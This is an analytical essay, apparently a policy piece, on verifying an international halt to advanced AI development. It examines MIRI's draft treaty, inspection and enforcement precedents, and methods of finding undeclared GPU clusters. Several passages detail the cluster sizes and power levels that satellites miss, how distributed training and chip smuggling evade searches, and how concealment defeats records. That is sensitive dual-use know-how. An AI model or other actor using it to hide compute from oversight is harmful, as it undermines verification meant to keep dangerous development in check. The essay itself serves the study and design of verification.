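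Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under pressure after a nerve agent attack that killed hundreds, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of its declared stockpile the next year. But al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, blamed the government for two sarin attacks in 2017. Syria had either kept some sarin or made more. Members eventually suspended some of its rights, including its vote. Al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) argues that the Convention has no real way to enforce its rules because it assumes that countries willing to join will also comply.

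Access improved only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. In January 2026, inspectors visited a military base and found 14 large storage containers (OPCW, 2026). Syria's new authorities had provided the information the team needed to travel safely. In May, AFP reported that inspectors, again with official backing, had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (*Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

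Governments probably avoided the procedure because a request can expose the intelligence behind it, a visit that finds nothing helps the accused, and the accused can respond with requests of its own. These reasons would all apply to AI chips, and the draft's veto would give governments even less reason to request an inspection. Scher and colleagues say precedents show that a measure is politically and practically possible, even if they do not prove that it will work. The precedent for challenge inspections shows only that governments will sign such a clause.

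### What chips leave behind

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that chip inspectors would lack, because nuclear work contaminates the places where it happens. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium there. In North Korea, inspectors could use the decay of plutonium in their samples to estimate when it had been separated.

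A training run leaves no such residue. If the owner had removed the chips, inspectors might find large power connections and empty racks, but they could not tell how much computing had taken place. If they found an unregistered cluster with its disks erased, they could prove a violation but could not tell whether the owner had finished training a dangerous model. A one-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive, so someone could have carried it out.

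For this reason inspectors have to arrive earlier in the process than they did in the nuclear cases. An enrichment plant takes years to build and more time to produce enough uranium for a bomb, so outsiders could expose Natanz and Fordow before either had enriched any uranium. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s that went unnoticed for two years, as Natanz did, could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the largest training runs had used when MIRI published its draft.

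Chips are easier to detect in other ways. A large cluster uses far more electricity than an enrichment plant, and few companies can make its components, whereas Iraq built much of its enrichment equipment itself. But Iraq's choice of an obsolete method is also a warning for chip searches, because governments that look for large clusters of Nvidia's latest products could miss a project that uses older hardware or a training method suited to scattered machines.

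### Protective actions

If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the violator to give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centers. The Council could not issue any of these orders against the United States or China without that country's agreement.

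Article XII avoids the veto by letting any member take protective actions without the Council's approval. The member needs credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat is over. It may not use these actions to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate.

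China could not send inspectors to a suspicious American building without American consent, but Article XII would allow it to bomb the building. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and China could veto any finding that it had acted wrongly. Negotiators who wanted force to be a last resort would make inspections easier to obtain than permission to attack.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how a government can misjudge such evidence. The United States claimed that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no active program, but the United States and its allies invaded the following March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years before. Under Article XII, the attacking government would also judge its own evidence, although the draft would forbid it to overthrow the other government.

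The legal basis is also weak. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers reject its use against a threat that is still developing. Members could agree not to treat a strike on one another as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of countries outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules discourage both cheating and reckless attacks. They cite the campaign against Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. It included the air strikes of June 2025 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many centrifuges and was reportedly built by the United States and Israel.

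Events since then have made the precedent less encouraging. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel attacked that day. *Iran* (Libnanews, 2026) reported that the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location. According to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News), inspectors have had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since those strikes, although they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026.

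Inspectors do not know what happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA estimates could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. A wider war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader. On 15 November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported. He also suggested that the IAEA wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked.

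The strikes may have achieved part of their aim. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that his agency had seen no sign since June 2025 of work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But the strikes left other governments less able to tell how much of the program survived. An attack on a data center could have the same effect. It might destroy most of the chips, but the government under attack might then expel inspectors from every other site and move the surviving servers. Copies of the model might also survive elsewhere.

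A reader of *The Coalition* thought it "very risky" for the United States and China to fight each other over AI, and much less risky for them to keep the technology from everyone else. In a separate essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI concedes that members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted they could stop an illegal project. Force would then have failed as a deterrent.

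### Leaving the agreement

Under MIRI's draft, a member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention shares this wording but requires 90 days' notice, while the draft requires 12 months. A withdrawing country would have to surrender or disable its clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines, and it would still be subject to protective actions after leaving.

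If the United States withdrew, it would have to give up its chip plants and AI data centers, so it might prefer to stop complying without formally leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

North Korea's departure from the NPT shows that a notice period may achieve little. In 1993 the country suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only that one day remained. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, but they did not stop the program. The draft's longer notice period would give other countries time to organize, but only if the departing government honored it.

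### Countries outside the agreement

The draft cannot give inspectors a right to enter countries that never joined. MIRI's essay argues that this would be manageable if the members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A non-member could not buy AI chips or the machines to manufacture them, and the chips it already had would wear out. It could rent computing power in member countries, but only on monitored chips. The draft would also require permission to sell non-members any computer chip made with processes from roughly the past 15 years, including chips for ordinary products. That would put great pressure on most economies to join.

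The research ban would apply to citizens and companies of member states wherever they worked, and researchers who moved abroad to evade it would risk arrest. Members would offer researchers paid work on safer subjects. Countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Members could close their markets to AI services from countries that refused to join.

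The argument is strongest if China joins, since no country outside the American and Chinese supply chains is close to making advanced AI chips. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a rival trying to reproduce every step of chip production. MIRI's team says China's progress is slow but considers its membership essential.

Old chips are a more immediate problem. Even if they wore out after three years, a non-member with 100,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP before then, and export controls would not prevent this in time. MIRI accepts that the countries with very large numbers of chips have to join, and would use economic incentives, then sanctions, to persuade them. Several of these countries depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, so the pressure might work, but it would have to work on all of them.

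The essay also lists ways in which a non-member with few chips could cause trouble. A handful of experienced researchers could move there and greatly improve its program. Members might secretly send work abroad. Companies that did not have to pay for safety and monitoring could undercut competitors in member countries, and those competitors would then lobby against joining. Better algorithms developed outside the agreement could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though MIRI's team thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. That estimate assumes fairly slow progress. If algorithms cut the computation needed twentyfold each year, as a MIRI analyst estimated, a program with a hundredth of the computation would catch up in about a year and a half, provided it could find the improvements itself.

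MIRI's team hopes its proposed agreement will have at least as many members as the NPT. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea. Diplomats generally count the treaty as a success because the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed small. Scher and colleagues write that an agreement on superintelligence cannot allow even one country to build it, so the NPT's record would be a failure by their standard.

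## Finding undeclared clusters

If a government declares 400 data centers and inspectors find that every one matches the register, the inspections still don't show whether there is an undeclared 401st.

All three plans depend on finding undeclared clusters, because none of them can control existing chips that their owner hides. But they provide for very different amounts of searching. *How to Catch a GPU* finds six kinds of detection measure in MIRI's draft and none in *Keep the Future Human*. It lists satellite images, aerial images and power monitoring for *A Narrow Path*, although the plan's licences put no regulator in charge of using them. The paper mainly concludes that as dangerous AI takes less computation, the search for hidden chips fails before the other parts of an agreement, because those parts concern chips that inspectors can already locate.

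### What a hidden cluster could do

Scher and colleagues are fairly confident of finding hidden clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but unsure about finding clusters of 1,000. Their draft agreement sets the legal limit at 16, so a cluster could be about 600 times the limit and still be no larger than the smallest they are fairly confident of finding.

With the settings the team used for 16 chips, 1,000 undeclared H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in 28 hours. The table gives the times for larger training runs, up to the largest that existed when MIRI published its draft.

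| Undeclared H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-4) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest runs of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 4 months | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| 100 | 3.2 years | 32 years | 160 years |

These times show how quickly a violator could break the rule, but they are a poor guide to when anyone would be in danger. Dozens of models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI proposed the ban, and none was a superintelligence. A violator with 10,000 chips could cross the legal limit in a day but would then need 1.6 years to match the largest companies' training runs as of 2025, and a run of that size might not produce anything catastrophic. The whole project would take longer, since developers use a lot of computation on experiments before the final run.

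Better algorithms would shorten these times, as would starting from a published model instead of training a new one. The table gives rough deadlines for searchers, who would have weeks or months to find 100,000 chips, a year or two to find 10,000, and several years to find 1,000. All of these deadlines would be shorter if the research ban failed.

### The search timetable

One proposed timetable starts with the largest clusters. Authorities would locate and start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 within 100 days, and the smallest within two years.

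Those dates closely match the time a banned training run would take. In one day, 10,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just short of the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the ban. So do 1,000 chips in 10 days and 100 chips in 100 days, while 16 chips need two years to reach the threshold. If the search kept to its schedule, a cluster at the bottom of each size range would come under monitoring just before it could finish a banned run. Larger clusters in the same range could finish one before their deadline. For example, a site with 9,000 chips would be due for monitoring by day 10 but could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on the second day.

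Scher and colleagues expect governments to know the location of domestic clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect, especially those above 10,000. On the first day, staff would go to the major data centers to keep anyone from removing chips, and aircraft would watch for suspicious activity. They expect most of the chips to be secured early because they estimate, from a statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers, that a small number of sites hold the vast majority. Such data would not include sites that nobody has reported, so the curve describes only the visible part of the industry.

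### Reports and sales records

Searchers would start with the owners' compulsory reports and the previous few years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Even a classified government program probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

Scher and colleagues rate each method for each size of cluster, once for domestic authorities and once for foreign governments checking on them. For foreign governments, mandatory reports get the top rating at every size down to 16 chips, although the government under suspicion would collect those reports. Sales records also get the top rating down to 16 chips for foreign governments, but only a middling rating below 1,000 chips for domestic authorities. One would expect the reverse, because domestic authorities would have the complete records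 and foreign inspectors might see only a sample. The ratings for foreign verification below 1,000 chips therefore look too generous.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates how large a hidden cluster could be, using figures from Epoch AI. Epoch counted 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to owners in China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. The paper suggests that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and it treats that number as a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster.

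An upper bound of a million H100s is not reassuring, because that many could match the largest training run of 2025 in about six days. To rule out a cluster of 10,000 using records alone, investigators would have to account for the world's chips to within one in 2,000, and the public count does not yet identify the owners of about one in five. Governments could do better, since they can demand records of what Epoch AI has to estimate.

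Ownership records also do not show where a chip is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers sites that hold only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million, because it aims to describe the biggest sites in detail. A government with a list of owners could ask each one for addresses, but the main concern here is the owners it could not ask.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation in a satellite image of an AI data center. A series of images also shows when workers cleared the land, when the roofs went on and when construction ended.

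The method gives detailed information on large sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts (MW) for computing. The estimate combines satellite images, regulatory filings, data on Google's chips and a model of how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. A smaller site, described in Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*, has about 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 MW. The images were clear enough for analysts to count 17 cooling units on the roof of a building still under construction, and to see the outline of the next one.

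No one was hiding either site. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news, rumors or existing databases, then finds the address in documents such as building permits. It uses the images mainly to confirm and measure what it already suspects. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure for any of those sources to mention. Epoch AI adds that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

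Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images, and *How to Catch a GPU* analyzes its errors. The program recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are very few, and the paper acknowledges that its 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies have better images and may well see smaller sites.

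Cooling equipment makes a cluster of 10,000 H100s easier to spot than a smaller one. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but give off about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires a row of cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and the cooling for 100 chips looks like ordinary air conditioning.

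As chips become more efficient, a violator can run more computing power without exceeding a given power threshold. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. Its power use per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44, close to the 1.6-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and Thiergart cite. If Clymer's threshold stayed at 10 MW, the largest cluster that his program might miss would grow in two years from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to about 23,000, based on the Omaha ratios. A halt would slow this growth by restricting research on more efficient chips, but only once it began.

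### Electricity

An H100 uses about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare with an average American home. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 of them with their servers use about 130 MW. A site that size needs high-voltage transmission lines, which are visible in commercial satellite images. Investigators could also ask utilities which customers have a large, steady load, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

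Other businesses also use electricity around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. That would be practical because there are few smelters, and a visitor could immediately tell one from a data center. These inspections would not cover a site that generates its own power, which Scher and Thiergart consider possible even on a substantial scale.

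Smaller clusters are harder to find because the number of similar places rises quickly as size decreases. The data center estimates come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| H100s | Power | What searchers could see from outside | Similar sites worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centers of this size or larger, plus mines and factories |
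| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of commercial customers with similar loads |

A small error rate would overwhelm foreign inspectors. If a country had 3,000 data centers of about 1 MW and analysts wrongly suspected a tenth of them, inspectors would need 15 years to visit all 300 at the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year. Domestic police have no such limit, so an honest government could check the 300 within months, but its rivals would have to take its word for most of the results. The team's ratings reflect this problem. Power monitoring gets the top rating for foreign verification of clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and no rating for smaller ones.

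### Technicians, suppliers and informants

People are a better source than images for the smaller sites, because someone has to sell the servers, wire the building, install the cooling and replace failed parts. Scher and colleagues propose that investigators interview AI researchers, data center operators, air-conditioning technicians and sales staff at server suppliers. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides the chips, so their suppliers' records could lead to a site whose owner had bought its chips quietly.

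Baker and colleagues also suggest a way to find an undeclared cluster inside a declared building. Inspectors could compare data centers with their design plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, and look for rooms that do not appear on the drawings.

Police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips to catch people assembling an illegal cluster. Scher and colleagues rate such sting operations very useful against domestic clusters of 16 to 100 chips, a range where satellites are useless. Foreign police could not run stings without violating the other country's sovereignty, so stings would not help with a secret government project.

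The proposal relies on informants to find undeclared clusters. The reasoning is that governments would sign such a treaty only if many people feared superintelligence, and that some of those people would work on any secret project and might report it. This is plausible, but it is the hardest of the proposal's claims to check because nobody knows how likely a technician is to come forward. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so they are less likely to be reported. Detection could also be slow, since the activities in the nuclear and chemical cases stayed secret for years.

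### Smuggled chips as a test

American export controls are an imperfect test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China received 660,000 H100-equivalents this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's computing power in AI chips and about a third of China's. It is in the upper half of the range of 100,000 to 1 million that MIRI's team had assumed.

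Epoch AI calculated the figure as a weighted blend of two estimates. For the export side, it listed public allegations about diverted or missing chips, discounted them for errors, and scaled them up for cases that nobody had noticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000.

The public allegations cover 12 cases and computing power equal to about 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through another company. They allege that this company could neither store nor use the quantities it was ordering, a mismatch that an auditor could have noticed. The US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company, but the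 allegations did not become public until long afterward.

In the other large case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found about 86,000. The discrepancy became public more than two years after the imports began. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did. They are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which in a single cluster could match the largest training run of 2025 in less than two months.

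A chip register would make such comparisons of purchases with on-site inventories routine. It would also share their limit, since this one revealed how many processors were missing but not where they were. Inspections were less reliable in another case. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one broker's order because it was so large, yet Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

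Smaller deals mostly surfaced because the sellers had to advertise for customers, which a secret state project would not do. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips online in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI took its cases from indictments and investigative reporting, not from satellite images or power data, which suggests that investigators find diverted chips sooner through records and people than through sensors.

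Estimates of how much diversion went undetected rest mostly on assumptions. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists have detected 25 percent of the diverted computing power, by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). Its range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model to estimate resales.

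Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 clusters of 10,000, which a halt would have to exclude. China's legal imports and domestic production come to about 1.2 million, so its total could be between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.6 million, the declaration could be complete or could omit more than a million, and American officials could not tell which from sales records.

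Smuggled chips are in some ways harder to find than undeclared chips would be under a treaty. American officials are looking for them in a country where selling them is legal. Under a treaty, the Chinese police would be looking too, and most of the owners are probably companies with no reason to hide from their own government. Epoch AI thinks most of the chips passed through dealers, who could be questioned. But a secret government project could be harder to find in one respect, because the smugglers wanted money, while a government that wanted 10,000 chips would need only 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled.

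### Covert chip production

Even a perfect search for existing chips would not be enough if a violator could make new ones in secret. Secret production seems to be the least urgent of the dangers. Scher and colleagues consider the supply chain hard to copy secretly, for the same reasons that it is easy to monitor. Besides ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's plants, *How to Catch a GPU* points to the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and to TSMC's dominance in the packaging that joins memory to processors. A secret producer would need a substitute for each of these.

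*How to Catch a GPU* judges that nobody can make leading AI chips covertly today, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide, and expects this to remain true for some years. This judgment rests on reasoning about the industry, not on a model of how many chips a hidden plant could produce. It also depends on the computing limits. If better algorithms let older and simpler chips do dangerous work, a smaller and simpler plant would be enough. The paper argues that such a plant would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied, so the search for clusters would already have failed by then.

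China is the main exception, because it has its own emerging chip industry and would not need to build anything in secret. The risk there is that a known plant reports fewer chips than it makes. Under the draft, monitors in the plant would address this risk if they arrived before any undeclared chips left.

If production monitoring worked, searchers would only need to find the hidden chips once, at the start of the agreement. This is a strong argument for concentrating money and staff on the first two years.

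### Chips scattered over many sites

A search for large buildings would miss a project that trained one model on many small groups of chips. The draft already forbids such projects, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an owner caught with one group could deny any connection to the others.

MIRI examined the problem with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments on training over slow connections. It then expanded the draft's definition of a covered cluster to include any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman had recommended this kind of limit. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run at the scale of leading models and requires five times as many sites.

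Spreading chips over more sites means more people could report them. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and calls it "highly unlikely" that the operation could stay secret. A simple calculation supports the direction of the argument. Suppose a violator spread 10,000 H100s over 667 sites, and each site had a 1 percent chance of being reported in a given year. If the chances were independent, the probability that no site was reported that year would be about 1 in 800. After a report, investigators would still have to connect that site to the rest.

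MIRI's case for inspections is less convincing. It suggests that the United States or China could inspect sites at random, but the draft requires both governments to approve each challenge inspection. MIRI also announced the change before releasing the full report behind the simulator. Baker and colleagues agree that spreading training across sites makes inspections less effective at finding hidden clusters, but they expect informants and records of who has held each chip to remain useful.

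### Would detection come before breakout?

The most optimistic published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in July 2026 proposed a joint American and Chinese system for controlling AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, reports the group's calculation that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records for the ones outside giant data centers. The group also calculates that if one government hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used those chips to develop the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

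The ten-year estimate and the table of training times measure different things. The table gives the time to repeat a known training run. On today's count, 1.5 percent of the world's chips is about 300,000, which could match the largest run of 2025 in under three weeks. Ten years is the group's estimate of how long a hidden project would take to turn a small share of the world's chips into AI powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else.

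The second question is the one that matters for safety, but its answer may not apply to a halt. Plan A lets companies keep developing AI in monitored data centers, under a ceiling that both governments raise together, so a hidden project competes with lawful systems that keep improving. Under a halt, lawful systems would stop improving, and a hidden project would have to surpass only the best model that existed when the halt began. But a halt would also restrict the published research that a hidden project could learn from. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how fast a small, isolated team can improve its algorithms, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely even for the open industry.

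The 98.5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the smuggling evidence. Epoch AI thinks that about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power has reached China through smuggling alone, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain hidden everywhere. Both could be right if the Chinese government found and declared nearly all of the smuggled chips. If the Chinese government were cheating, American investigators would have few records to help them find those chips.

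*How to Catch a GPU* considers sites mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if no one deliberately conceals them. With concealment, it says investigators cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Clusters in that range could match the largest training run of 2025 in two months to 1.6 years.

Outsiders might find a site before it was finished, as they did with Iran's enrichment plants. A large data center takes months or years to build, and satellites can record the cleared land and construction before any chips arrive. Searchers would have both the construction period and the training time to find a site begun after the agreement took effect, but only the training time to find one finished beforehand.

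Whether investigators could find undeclared clusters depends heavily on what exists when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but expect this to change as governments come to see superintelligence as a matter of national power. They recommend that governments start locating chips and data centers now. Investigators could compare each country's first declaration with sales records and dated satellite images from before the negotiations, but those images cannot be taken later.
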